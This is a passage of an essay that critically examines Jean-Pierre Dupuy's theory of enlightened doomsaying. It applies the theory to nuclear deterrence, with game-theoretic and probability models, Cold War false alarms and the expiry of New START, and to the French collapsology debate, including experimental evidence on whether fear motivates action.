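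In its pure form, MAD requires each country to leave itself undefended. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might dare to strike first, so its defences would alarm the other side. Dupuy points out that armed forces hate to give up defence and that neither superpower ever ruled out striking first. He therefore doubts that deterrence is the main reason for the long nuclear peace. But no Cold War missile defence could have stopped more than a small part of a large attack, so both countries stayed vulnerable whether or not their generals accepted it.

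### Why retaliate when it is too late?

The central difficulty appears in a game with two moves. An attacker decides whether to strike, and if he does, the defender decides whether to surrender or retaliate. The payoffs are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Attacker gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, then surrender | 1 | −1 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −100 | −100 |

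After an attack, the defender loses 1 by surrendering and 100 by retaliating, so she surrenders. The attacker works this out by backward induction and strikes. The threat of retaliation would have kept the peace if he had believed it, but he has no reason to. For Dupuy, the paradox is that deterrence is rational only as long as it rests on a threat that nobody could rationally carry out.

Perfect prediction gives the same answer as backward induction here, even though it allowed the baker to trust his customer. If an attack were going to end in retaliation, the attacker would have foreseen this and not attacked, so the players rule retaliation out. That leaves surrender as the only response to an attack. The attacker therefore attacks, because he gets 1 if the defender surrenders and 0 if he does not attack.

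Perfect prediction does worse than backward induction when the defender is vengeful enough to prefer retaliation to surrender. Suppose retaliation lowers her payoff by only 0.5, while surrender still lowers it by 1. Under backward induction, the attacker now expects retaliation and leaves her alone. Under perfect prediction, he still attacks and she still surrenders, because the players rule out retaliation by looking only at his payoffs. Perfect prediction makes the customer trustworthy, but it prevents this defender from deterring an attack. Dupuy therefore needs some imperfection in the prediction for the threat to work.

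He gives a second reason why deterrence shouldn't work. Criminal law deters partly because some people break it and others see them punished. Nuclear deterrence can't offer such examples, because even one failure would be too many. *MAD Thinking* (Bryar, 2024), a review of two of Dupuy's books, reports his conclusion, the prudential paradox, that deterrence has to work perfectly but fails if it does.

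That seems wrong as a general rule. People keep away from a cliff edge without having watched anyone fall, because they understand what would happen. Governments know what warheads do from Hiroshima and from hundreds of tests. But they have never observed whether the leaders of a ruined country would take pointless revenge, which is again the problem of the incredible threat.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

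A leader could make the threat believable by seeming mad. In an essay for the review Inference, Dupuy recalls that Richard Nixon called this his "Madman Theory". Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to frighten Moscow into helping him, but American troops went on fighting in Vietnam for more than three years.

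Thomas Schelling, an American economist, found an answer in 1960 that requires no madness. He called it "the threat that leaves something to chance". The defender doesn't threaten to choose annihilation. She lets a situation develop in which it may happen although nobody chooses it, for instance because a frightened commander loses contact with his superiors. Let q be the chance that an attack gets out of control in this way. With the payoffs above, the attacker can expect

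(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−100) = 1 − 101q

which is negative as soon as q exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. A small chance of disaster is therefore enough to deter him, even if he is sure that the defender would never retaliate on purpose.

In Schelling's argument, q is the chance that things would go wrong *if* somebody attacked. A potential attacker who knows this does not attack, so the chance of war in this game is zero. Deterrence works perfectly without any war in the future, because the attacker only has to know what would happen after an attack.

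Bernard Brodie, one of the first American nuclear strategists, wrote in 1973 that deterrence works well partly because people fear that it may fail in some great crisis. In those circumstances, he said, "one does not tempt fate." In the 1980s McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, called a related view "existential deterrence". It holds that large arsenals deter by existing, whatever governments say they will do with them. The philosopher David Lewis, who favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, agreed that "you don't tangle with tigers", whatever their intentions.

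In the *Inference* essay, Dupuy objects that each state must still believe that the others are in awe of its power, so the credibility problem returns. Schelling's calculation largely answers this objection, since an attacker who is 98% sure of escaping retaliation should still not attack. The more serious limitation is that existential deterrence may prevent only the gravest attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when many governments already believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear submarines.

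### Intending what it would be wrong to do

Gregory Kavka, an American philosopher, showed in 1978 that deterrence also sets ordinary moral beliefs against each other. Dupuy's version uses the American threat against North Korea and assumes, for the sake of argument, that no other policy would keep the peace:

1. It is right to form the intention to kill a million North Koreans if their government attacks.
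2. It would be wrong to kill them.
3. If it is wrong to do something, it is wrong to intend to do it.

These can't all be true. Dupuy says that French doctrine avoids the contradiction by weakening the third. France forms the intention to kill up to sixty million people so that it will never have occasion to do so. Specialists call this intention "self-stultifying", but Dupuy thinks the term only names the puzzle and doesn't solve it.

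A sensible person may not be able to form such an intention. In a later example of Kavka's, a billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She would get the money tomorrow morning, before the time came to drink. She knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, so she probably can't intend to, however much she wants the money. A president who knows that retaliation would be pointless has the same difficulty intending to retaliate.

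David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt an intention, it is rational to act on it, even after deterrence has failed. This would make the threat credible, but the president would have to kill millions of people to carry out a plan that had already failed. Gauthier later stopped applying this view to threats that fail.

Lewis thought that somebody who sincerely intended to retaliate, in order to save lives, would be a strange mixture of good and evil. But he denied that real governments need such people, because their weapons deter even if nobody intends to retaliate. In Britain, for example, each new prime minister writes a sealed letter that tells submarine commanders what to do if the country has been destroyed. Officials destroy the letter unopened when the prime minister leaves office. No enemy can know whether the letter orders retaliation,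 so the submarines deter equally well if it doesn't. Lewis's argument seems the best reply to Kavka, although it requires submarine crews to rehearse for years an act that their prime minister may have forbidden.

### The accident that has to remain in the future

Dupuy traces all these paradoxes to ordinary branching time and claims that they vanish in projected time. His catastrophic version of Guesnerie's formula refuted itself, because people would act to prevent a catastrophe they foresaw as certain, so it could not be a fixed point. In his 2005 Stanford paper, he tried to rescue the formula by requiring that the image of the catastrophe be credible enough to trigger the actions that would prevent it, "barring an accident".

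Dupuy argues that in projected time, only what belongs to the future can influence the present. If deterrence worked perfectly, nuclear war would not belong to the future, so it could not deter anyone. A residual accident must therefore remain part of the future, with a small weight that he calls ε. Deterrence then works with weight 1 − ε, but only if ε is greater than zero.

In ordinary time, something that fails with probability ε trivially succeeds with probability 1 − ε. Dupuy adds that deterrence, though increasingly reliable as ε shrinks, suddenly collapses when ε is zero.

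Dupuy compares the accident to a slip of the pen in a text that already exists. He insists that it isn't one branch of a fork, because "There are no branching paths in projected time." He also compares the future to a quantum system in a superposition of two states, war and no war. The future contains both until the present determines which one occurs. Bryar quotes the later book to the same effect.

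The first step is the weak one. Schelling's attacker is deterred by what *would* happen if he struck, even if it never happens. Dupuy cannot say this because projected time excludes events that could have happened but never do, so he needs the residual accident to solve a problem that his own theory of time created.

It is also hard to believe that deterrence would collapse if the risk of war were exactly zero. On this account, governments would stay careful if the chance of war were one in a trillion but not if there were no chance at all, and no real government could tell the difference. Nobody could test the claim either, because no real arsenal has a risk of exactly zero. From the early 1960s the United States fitted many of its warheads with coded locks, which made unauthorised use less likely, and there is no sign that the Soviet Union became bolder as a result.

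The quantum comparison adds little. Physicists need superposition because the possibilities interfere with each other. Opening a second slit in a screen, for example, can reduce the number of particles that reach some points behind it. Dupuy describes no such interference between war and peace. In 2005 he called ε a probability, but in the introduction to *The War That Must Not Occur* he says that the notion of probability has no validity here, and writes instead of the "degree" of a catastrophe's "future necessity". Without probabilities, it is unclear what it means for deterrence to work with weight 1 − ε.

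Dupuy concludes from his solution that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an abomination. If the potential and the actual coincide, a state able to kill a billion people has, in a sense, already killed them. But by his own account the future also contains the war not happening, and with far more weight, so one could equally say that the state has already spared them. A simpler objection to nuclear weapons, which holds under any theory of time, is that they expose people to a real risk of death without their consent.

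### How small can the risk become?

An ordinary probability model reproduces part of Dupuy's idea. In the example of the announced catastrophe, every percentage point of announced risk lowered the real risk by nine points. If it lowers the risk of nuclear war by k points instead, a forecast of p leaves a real risk of

R(p) = max(0, 1 − kp)

The forecast comes true only if p = 1 − kp, so

p = 1 / (1 + k)

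This is 10% when k is 9, as before, and 1% when k is 99. It is never zero, however large k becomes.

Dupuy would not accept this as an account of ε, because the model treats war and peace as two branches and p as the chance of one of them, which he denies. In the model, the risk also falls smoothly towards zero as people react more strongly, with no sudden collapse.

Strong reactions have a drawback that Dupuy doesn't discuss. Suppose k is 9 and the forecaster mistakenly announces 11% instead of 10%. People overreact, and the real risk drops to 1%. If he then announces 1%, they relax and the risk jumps to 91%. Daily corrections brought the traffic forecast closer to the truth, but here they move the forecast further from it. Governments that swing between panic and complacency may be in more danger than a low average risk suggests.

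It also matters how long a period the forecast covers. If it covers one year, and the risk stays the same and is independent from year to year, then a 1% risk passes 50% within 70 years:

1 − 0.99^70 ≈ 0.505

| k | Yearly risk | Risk over 70 years | Years until it passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 99.9% | 7 |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% | 69 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 6.8% | 693 |

So a deterrent that works 99 times in 100 is a poor one if governments have to rely on it every year.

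### Fate, postponed

In *Anders et la menace nucléaire*, Dupuy writes, without mentioning an accident, that nuclear apocalypse will necessarily happen but that people can delay it. He takes this idea from Günther Anders, who wrote that humanity has lived since 1945 in a *Frist*, a period of respite.

Dupuy is inconsistent about how long the respite can last. In the 2023 introduction he says that it may be within our power to postpone the catastrophe for ever. But *Diabolical Diagramming* quotes another passage, in which he says that fate may forget about us for a very long time, "but not forever". This matters because a war that people postpone for ever never happens, so it wasn't necessary.

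The second wording has a clear meaning if the yearly risk is constant. At a risk of 1% a year, war is almost certain eventually, and the average wait is 100 years. Cutting the risk to 0.1% lengthens the average wait to 1,000 years, so people could truthfully say that war is coming and that they are putting it off.

But this is true only if the risk stops falling. If governments started with an annual risk of 1% and halved it every year, the risks of all future years would add up to no more than 2%, so war would probably never come, even though no year would be completely safe. A small chance of an accident every year therefore doesn't make catastrophe inevitable, and Dupuy's readers don't have to choose between perfect safety and eventual catastrophe.

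Some readers of Dupuy's *Inference* essay thought he had conceded too much to the strategists. One correspondent in *Inference* (2018) complained that Dupuy too leaves humanity stuck with the danger forever. Another argued there that emphasising a concept as flawed as deterrence adds to the risk. The first complaint is a fair criticism of the fated version of his theory. The second is less fair, since he calls possessing nuclear weapons immoral and spends much of his book on how easily deterrence could fail.

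### False alarms and luck

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, replied "We lucked out" when asked what had protected humanity during the Cold War. Historians have since found many incidents that seem to support him. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had run a training exercise on the live system. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system signalled the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would not begin with so few and reported the signal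 as a false alarm.

The Cuban crisis as a whole fits what Brodie and Dupuy say about fear. It badly frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and in 1963 their governments set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the American government learned of the submarine's torpedo only decades later, and Petrov's alarm stayed secret until the 1990s, so neither could have made anyone in Washington more careful at the time. An accident that leaders don't know about increases the danger but does not help deter them. Dupuy's ε would therefore have to measure the risk that leaders perceive, which may be very different from the real one.

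Petrov's decision also counts against a rule in *The War That Must Not Occur*. Dupuy writes that in the nuclear age people must treat every alert from an early warning system as though it were true. If Petrov had done so, he would have reported an American attack to his superiors. Dupuy presumably means that a false alarm should frighten people as much as a real one, so that they repair whatever caused it. This is good advice once the alarm is over, and after the 1979 incident the American air force built a separate site for testing its warning software. But it is terrible advice for the officer at the screen, who has to decide within minutes and will nearly always be looking at a false alarm.

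Specialists disagree about how close these incidents came to war. The American political scientist Scott Sagan found in the 1990s that safety measures sometimes failed together or created new dangers. Benoît Pelopidas, a French scholar who has also written on Dupuy, argues that governments overestimate their control over nuclear crises because they ignore the role of luck. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, has reviewed the best-known cases and thinks most came less close to war than people say, because several safeguards remained between the error and a launch. Petrov, for example, had no authority to launch anything, so he was not the last safeguard. But safeguards run by frightened people can fail for the same reason at the same time, so counting them probably exaggerates the margin of safety.

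Dupuy finds luck an incomplete explanation, because we can't tell whether chance caused each incident or averted the disaster. He compares the nuclear peace to a coin that keeps coming up heads. He says it must come up tails one day, "not least because this should have happened long ago". This is the gambler's fallacy, because a coin that has landed heads eighty times in a row is no more likely to land tails on the next toss, and such a run is reason to suspect that it has two heads.

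The long peace provides some evidence about the risk. If the risk of nuclear war were 10% a year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one would have been about 1 in 5,000. At 5% a year it would have been under 2%, and at 1% about 44%. The higher figures are therefore very hard to believe, but 1% is quite compatible with the record, and it is still enough to make war more likely than not within a lifetime. In Church Life Journal's *Nuclear Peace as the Mock Version of the Gospel*, Dupuy says that people should no longer ask why there has been no nuclear war since 1945, but when there will be one. The evidence justifies much of that worry, but it doesn't show that a war is certain.

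### The Doomsday Clock and the end of New START

The best-known public warning of this kind is the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by scientists who had worked on the bomb. Midnight stands for the end of civilization. One of the magazine's founders, Eugene Rabinowitch, wanted to "frighten men into rationality". In *L'Horloge de la fin du monde*, Defilippi (2021) calls the clock a successful example of enlightened doomsaying because it combines expert judgement with fear and makes people see the present from the point of view of the end.

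In 1947, the artist Martyl Langsdorf set the first clock at seven minutes to midnight because it looked right to her. The scientists moved it to two minutes in 1953, after American and Soviet thermonuclear tests, and back to seventeen in 1991, when the two countries signed a treaty to reduce their strategic weapons. They have also considered climate change since 2007. In January 2026 they set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

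The comparison with Dupuy is only partly convincing. The Doomsday Clock's hands can move backwards, as Defilippi notes, so midnight is a danger people may approach or avoid, as in ordinary branching time. The setting isn't a probability, and nobody can check it against events. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis, which ended before the scientists could respond.

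Defilippi judges the clock a success mainly because it suits its purpose and because others have imitated it, for example with a climate countdown in New York in 2020. He grants that its effect on the public needs more study, and he worries that leaders could use a permanent countdown to justify giving up individual freedoms. People may also get used to the clock. It has stood at two minutes or less to midnight since 2018, and the scientists now move it forward by only a few seconds at a time to show that the world is getting worse.

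One reason for the 2026 setting was the decline of arms control. The United States and Russia abandoned the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. That left New START, signed in 2010, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers and allowed each to inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to respect the limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no formal agreement to replace it.

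Inspections matter because, as Dupuy points out, a government that fears a first strike may decide to strike first, which he calls "retaliation in advance". The less each side knows about the other's forces, the more it has to assume the worst. He adds that nobody can tell whether an incoming ballistic missile carries a nuclear warhead until it lands, and that Russia has announced it will treat any such missile as nuclear. Limits and inspections reduce the chance of a fatal mistake but do not eliminate it. In Dupuy's theory, the important distinction is between no risk and any risk, but whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.1% matters enormously to the people living under these weapons.

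## The French quarrel over collapse: is doomsaying fatalism?

In 2015 Pablo Servigne, a French agronomist, and Raphaël Stevens, a Belgian environmental adviser, published *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How Everything Can Collapse"). They argued that industrial society would break down within a few decades because its financial, energy and ecological troubles would worsen one another. They called the study of this breakdown collapsology. According to Igalens (2024), Servigne claims to have coined the word in 2014.

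The book sold more than 100,000 copies. Li Vigni, Blanchard and Tasset report in *Theories of Global Collapse* that by 2019 virtually every news outlet in France had interviewed Servigne or discussed the theory. According to Fabula, a publisher was advertising the sequel in the corridors of the Paris metro in summer 2018, which is rare for a book of social science.

Servigne and Stevens quoted Jonas's defence of alarmists and credited Dupuy with the idea that people are most likely to avoid a catastrophe if they regard it as certain. But they went further than either. Jonas announced disaster so that people would prevent it, whereas Servigne and Stevens thought that preventing it would be very difficult and that people could only soften some of its effects. Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, quotes their claim that collapse is certain and therefore not tragic, because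 saying so makes it possible to avoid catastrophic consequences.

### Certain or necessary?

In October 2019, Dupuy disowned his followers in an article for the French online review AOC, where he called catastrophist ecology simplistic. He thought that announcing a catastrophe in order to avert it can spur people to act, but that announcing it as certain closes off the future and leaves them nothing to do. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy (2020) calls the formula his followers attributed to him absurd and says that they confuse the certain with the necessary.

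Certainty concerns what somebody knows, while necessity concerns whether things could have been otherwise. Someone who has just watched a coin land heads is certain of the result, though it could have landed tails. The trillion-trillionth digit of pi couldn't have been different, but nobody is certain what it is. So Dupuy can consistently hold that a catastrophe is necessary without claiming to know that it will happen.

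Still, Dupuy was easy to misread. His 2002 book is subtitled *Quand l'impossible est certain* ("When the impossible is certain"), and in 2005 he wrote that there was little or no uncertainty about the coming catastrophe. A reader who took these statements literally would have reached roughly the same conclusion as Servigne and Stevens.

In 2020, Dupuy mainly criticizes Yves Cochet, a mathematician and former environment minister who belongs to the same movement. Cochet had written in 2019 that the collapse of globalized society was possible from 2020, probable in 2025 and certain by about 2030, and that people could now change its course only marginally. The collapse did not happen in 2025. Dupuy thinks that such announcements discourage people as much as blind optimism does. Inaction makes collapse more likely, so it helps to prove the optimists wrong and those who announce collapse right.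 Dupuy quotes the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1949 that anyone who considers war certain helps to bring it about, and that anyone who considers peace certain grows careless and drifts into war.

Dupuy's own prophet would announce that people are going to avoid the disaster, which would be only faintly present in the announcement, like a watermark in paper. Dupuy compares it to a dissenting opinion, which a court publishes along with the majority's judgment although the two contradict each other. This applies the residual accident from his theory of deterrence to what a prophet should say in public. It is a surprising position for a doomsayer, because Dupuy's original complaint was that people ignore disasters that seem merely possible, and a disaster with a vanishingly small weight seems even easier to ignore. Noah moved his neighbours by mourning them as if they were already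 dead. If he had told them that they would survive, with only a faint possibility of drowning, the carpenter would probably not have come to help him build the ark.

Servigne and Stevens do not seem to have published a direct reply, but their book contains the beginnings of one. Sesame (2021) quotes their challenge that anyone who accuses them of pessimism must prove concretely where they are wrong. But the burden of proof is theirs, because they called collapse certain. In August 2019 six French researchers, including the climatologist Jean Jouzel, answered them in *Le Monde*. According to the newspaper's summary that November, the six considered a collapse possible but not certain, and expected a series of partial collapses that might eventually make a decent life impossible. The computer model behind much of this literature, from the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, doesn't support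 certainty either. Its makers wrote in a later edition that they had no faith in the precise numbers it produced.

A better defence is that Servigne and Stevens treat the collapse as fixed but not the suffering it causes. People who learn that a hurricane will certainly reach their town still board up their windows and drive inland. Likewise, someone who is sure that the supermarkets will one day be empty has a reason to learn to grow food. It is coherent to be fatalistic about the event but not the harm, though this risks weakening the case for cutting emissions, which might still prevent the collapse or make it much smaller. Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, conclude that the dispute arose largely because the collapsologists misread Dupuy and he misread them in turn. That seems right about Servigne and Stevens, who often stress how uncertain their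 forecasts are, but less so about Cochet, who put dates on the collapse.

Other readers complain that Dupuy isn't fatalist enough. The French philosopher and psychoanalyst Pierre-Henri Castel is not convinced that a catastrophe can be both inevitable and avoidable, and prefers to assume that humanity will die out within a few centuries. Gillouard objects on more practical grounds that enlightened doomsaying suits a sudden disaster such as nuclear war, which an error might set off and vigilance can postpone. But global warming results from billions of ordinary acts that are going according to plan, so there is no accident to keep postponing.

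### Fear, survival and politics

The collapsologists' success also revived an older quarrel about whether ecologists should frighten people. The French essayist Pascal Bruckner had argued in *Le Fanatisme de l'apocalypse* (2011) that fear had become an ideology. On his account, ecological alarm is a secular version of original sin, in which every flight and steak is a fault for which the planet will punish humanity. He thought that people who hear of so many coming disasters become numb or obedient, and lose confidence in the inventions that might help them.

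Dupuy partly agrees, since he accuses the collapsologists of spreading panic. But he thinks optimism is also an ideology, and that it grows stronger as disaster approaches. In *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement*, Dupuy (2022) borrows a fable from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A sailor sets out in thick fog, not knowing whether he is crossing a pond, a lake or an ocean. The longer he sails without seeing land, the more reason he has to think he is on an ocean and the far shore is still a long way off. So he expects the longest remaining voyage just before the shore appears.

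The mathematics is simple if sizes follow what is called a power law. Suppose that the chance of a crossing lasting more than t days is 1/t², for any t from 1 upwards. Then for a sailor who has already been at sea for t days,

expected days remaining = t

After 10 days he should expect another 10, and after 100 days another 100. Dupuy sees the same pattern in financial bubbles and in Bernard Madoff, the American swindler, who found it harder to believe in his downfall the longer his scheme lasted. Dupuy concludes that optimists ought to be catastrophists precisely because they are optimists.

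The sailor in the fable is reasoning correctly. His chance of reaching the shore the next day falls from about 17% after 10 days to about 2% after 100. One day he will be badly surprised, but predicting land every morning would have made him wrong far more often. The fable also fits the climate poorly. The sailor grows confident because he can't see how big the water is, whereas scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air and know that more of it means more warming. Someone who takes comfort from each year without a collapse is ignoring that evidence and, unlike the sailor, reasoning badly.

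Michaël Foessel, a French philosopher, objects in *Après la fin du monde* (2012) that the end of the world is a bad starting point for politics. He uses "world" to mean a shared setting in which people can still choose between different ways of living, not just a planet with humans on it. If survival becomes the overriding goal, citizens stop asking what kind of society they want, and whoever promises to keep them alive can claim emergency powers.

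Dupuy has a good answer to this, because survival is not his main aim. In the 2022 essay he says people should perhaps fear a long decline more than a sudden end, because they can adapt to almost any misery. His example is Easter Island, which the American scholar Jared Diamond made famous in *Collapse*, the book Dupuy credits with starting the French movement. Diamond says the islanders cut down all their trees and destroyed their own society. Dupuy prefers the account of two archaeologists, Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, who blame rats that ate the palms and call the islanders' story a success because they adapted. (Genetic evidence published in 2024 also counts against a population collapse before Europeans arrived.) Dupuy accepts that the islanders survived, partly by eating the rats, but their gods and their statue-building were gone, and he asks whether we want to live like that. Foessel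 asks the same question, and the two men disagree mainly about whether fear helps people to ask it.

The philosopher Catherine Larrère and the agronomist Raphaël Larrère called their 2020 book *Le pire n'est pas certain* ("The Worst Is Not Certain"). In an interview with IHU Unisinos (2020), they distinguish Dupuy from the collapsologists and place him with Jonas, among those who imagine a disaster in order to avoid it. They mainly criticize the collapsologists, whose certainty, in Catherine Larrère's words, risks "leading to a form of impotence". A single planetary collapse is too large for anyone to govern, so people who think only about it overlook what they could do locally. Thoreau and Zitouni (2018), in *Contre l'effondrement*, similarly say that the story of collapse robs people of their collective futures.

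Dupuy could accept the Larrères' title, since he too denies that the worst is certain. He would probably doubt that local action is enough, because a village that gives up oil has almost no effect on its climate. Some people who believe in collapse have also pursued local alternatives, which counts against the charge that the belief closes them off. Li Vigni and his colleagues describe Adrastia, an association of about six hundred people who consider decline unavoidable. In a 2019 survey, nearly three quarters of the members who responded said they had changed how they lived, for example by giving up flying or learning to grow food. Adrastia also urges its members to run for mayor. In Gironde, in south-west France, the president of the departmental council attended an alarming lecture on collapse in 2018 and then launched programmes for local food and participatory democracy.

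The Larrères' interview includes an example of fear working. French foresters, who wrongly believed that people had deforested the Sahara, warned that the mountains would end up the same way and obtained laws to replant them. The alarm's success is a problem for Bruckner, but because the story was false, it should also worry anyone who wants the public to trust the next warning.

In 2019 the philosopher Pierre Charbonnier raised the question of class, accusing the collapsologists of spreading "a survivalist discourse from which politics is absent" and of forgetting the millions of people stuck in suburban sprawl. An engineer with two cars can sell one and take up gardening, but a cleaner who lives forty kilometres from her job can't. Adrastia's membership, mostly well-educated executives and professionals, supports his criticism. Servigne's defenders point out that he calls himself an anarchist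 and has supported Extinction Rebellion, which blocks roads to demand climate action. In Dupuy's defence, one could cite his work with Illich in the 1970s, when he calculated that French drivers travelled at about the speed of a brisk walk if they counted the hours they worked to pay for their cars. That is a serious analysis of why people get stuck, but it plays no part in enlightened doomsaying, where Dupuy writes of "we" throughout and rarely says who is doing the damage.

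### Who has to agree?

Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear risk, makes a related criticism. According to *Diabolical Diagramming*, he observes that Dupuy never translates his doctrine into politics, and that the difficulty of applying it might lead people to do nothing and hope for luck. The Doomsday Clock, which Defilippi considers a working example of the doctrine, communicates danger but doesn't set out what a parliament should do or who should pay for it.

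Dupuy sketched a political form of his theory in 2020. He admits that a lone prophet succeeds best when his audience doesn't realize that he has already taken its reactions into account. That sounds like manipulation, and Chollet and Felli, in *Le catastrophisme écologique contre la démocratie*, argue that talk of future catastrophe often hides a plan for organizing the present. In what Dupuy calls the more democratic version, the group is its own prophet. Its members, or their representatives, agree on an image of the future and then treat it as fixed. Nobody is deceived, because they all know it is a convention. But they have to agree on the image first, and on climate the lack of agreement is most of the problem.

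Shores doubts that fossil fuel interests would join, and adds in *Diabolical Diagramming* that they may plan to use their profits to escape the results. He recounts a story by the American writer Douglas Rushkoff, whom five wealthy men invited to talk about the future of technology. One of the men was already building a bunker, and the group spent much of the time asking how to keep control of their armed guards after society collapsed and money became worthless.

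This story damages Dupuy's theory more than Shores says. The five men believed in the catastrophe. They took it as a fixed part of the future, planned around it and spent money on it, which Dupuy says most people fail to do. They didn't try to prevent it, because they expected to survive it at other people's expense. So believing in a catastrophe isn't enough to make people try to prevent it, even when they have the power to act. Castel goes further and imagines that some of the rich already know the end is coming and have decided to enjoy themselves until then. He offers this as a thought experiment, but Gillouard thinks it has one advantage over Jonas and Dupuy because it gives people an opponent.

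Shores proposes a different model of time, based on the work of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze (1925–1995). Deleuze admired the painter Francis Bacon's method. Bacon would start on a recognizable image, then throw paint at part of the canvas or scrub it with a rag, and let the accident suggest something new. In one case, a bird landing in a field became a carcass, an umbrella and a bloodied skull. Deleuze called the disruptive marks a "diagram". Shores combines this with Deleuze's account of a sea battle, in which every oar and projectile pulls events towards one outcome or another, and nobody has won until it is over. On this view, the present is a struggle between several futures. Shores argues that people who want to avoid a ruined climate should create small catastrophes now for the fossil fuel industry, in the hope that the effects will spread as Bacon's did across the canvas.

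This model again treats time as branching, so Shores has to explain why it wouldn't make people complacent. He answers that it is meant for people who already feel close to defeat. Telling them that the outcome is open gives them hope, whereas it would only reassure people who feel safe. The distinction is sensible, and it suggests that the best way to describe the future depends on who is listening. His second answer is that when catastrophe is very likely, making the outcome less predictable can only reduce the risk. This holds only if catastrophe really is that likely. Disruption that led to an even chance of disaster would help if the chance had been 90%, but would make things worse if it had been 30%. Shores also assumes that disruption spreads in the right direction. He cites a book by Extinction Rebellion on how to block traffic so that drivers join the protest instead of resenting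 it, but gives no evidence of how often drivers join.

### What experiments show about fear

Critics who call doomsaying fatalist usually mean that it will make people give up, which is partly an empirical question. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues, covers 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. The studies compared people who saw a frightening message, often about health, with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. This effect is modest, with the average person who saw the frightening message scoring higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired, which is evidence against Bruckner's claim that it makes people numb.

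The effect was larger when the message also told people they could protect themselves, and larger for one-off actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits. An earlier and stricter meta-analysis, by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013), found that a threat changed behaviour only when people thought they could do something about it. This matters for Dupuy because people could do nothing about a catastrophe that really was fixed. Nearly all the successful messages said what would happen *unless* people acted, as Bison Futé does for drivers.

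The results for climate change are less encouraging. Madalina Vlasceanu and more than two hundred colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one that described the effects of climate change in the gloomiest terms raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other. But participants could also do a tedious task, screening pages of numbers, and each page they completed paid for planting a tree. None of the interventions made people do more of this, and the gloomy one made them do less. So fear may do more to make people share information than to make them put in effort, though such a short experiment cannot show the effects of years of worry. In a later American study of 17 interventions and 31,324 people, Danielle Goldwert and colleagues (2025) found that the most consistently effective message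 stressed how much people can achieve together and how good it feels to take part.

A game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran in 2008 comes closer to Dupuy's problem. Groups of six German students received €40 each and could pay some of it into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they all risked losing the rest. The researchers varied how likely that loss was.

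| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 |

Dupuy could find some support in this result. People responded far more strongly to near-certain disaster than to possible disaster, though even then half the groups failed. But at 10% the students were right not to pay, since a player who gave nothing could expect to keep €36, while one who paid a fair share would keep €20. The 90% was also the chance of loss only if the group fell short, so the students were never told that they would lose the money whatever they did.

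None of these studies tests belief in a fixed future. To do that, researchers would have to tell some people that a catastrophe will happen, others that it will happen unless they act, and others that it will happen but they can delay it, then compare their behaviour over months. The nearest evidence comes from surveys, in which Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith (2019) found that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour or to be willing to pay more to fight it. This supports the critics, although some people may call the problem unstoppable to excuse their existing inaction.

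Evidence from activists suggests instead that the thought of collapse can move people to act. Li Vigni and colleagues cite interviews with young French environmentalists, many of whom said it had drawn them into the movement. They also cite the political scientist Luc Semal, who found that fear could motivate British and French activists more than hope when they faced it together in meetings with experienced guides. But people driven to despair by the idea of collapse don't attend such meetings, so research conducted there misses them. The French philosopher Simone Weil predicted the collapse of industrial society in 1934 and, as Gillouard notes, went on fighting oppression until her death, but she was unusual.

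### The pandemic as a check

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Dupuy could compare his theory with a catastrophe as it happened. In *La catastrophe ou la vie* (2021) he attacks intellectuals who played down the danger or accused governments of worshipping mere biological life. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben wrote on 26 February 2020 of "the invention of an epidemic" and compared the disease to flu. By the end of June, Italy had recorded nearly 35,000 deaths. The French philosopher André Comte-Sponville said he would rather catch the virus in a free country than escape it in a totalitarian one, and objected to sacrificing the young for the old.

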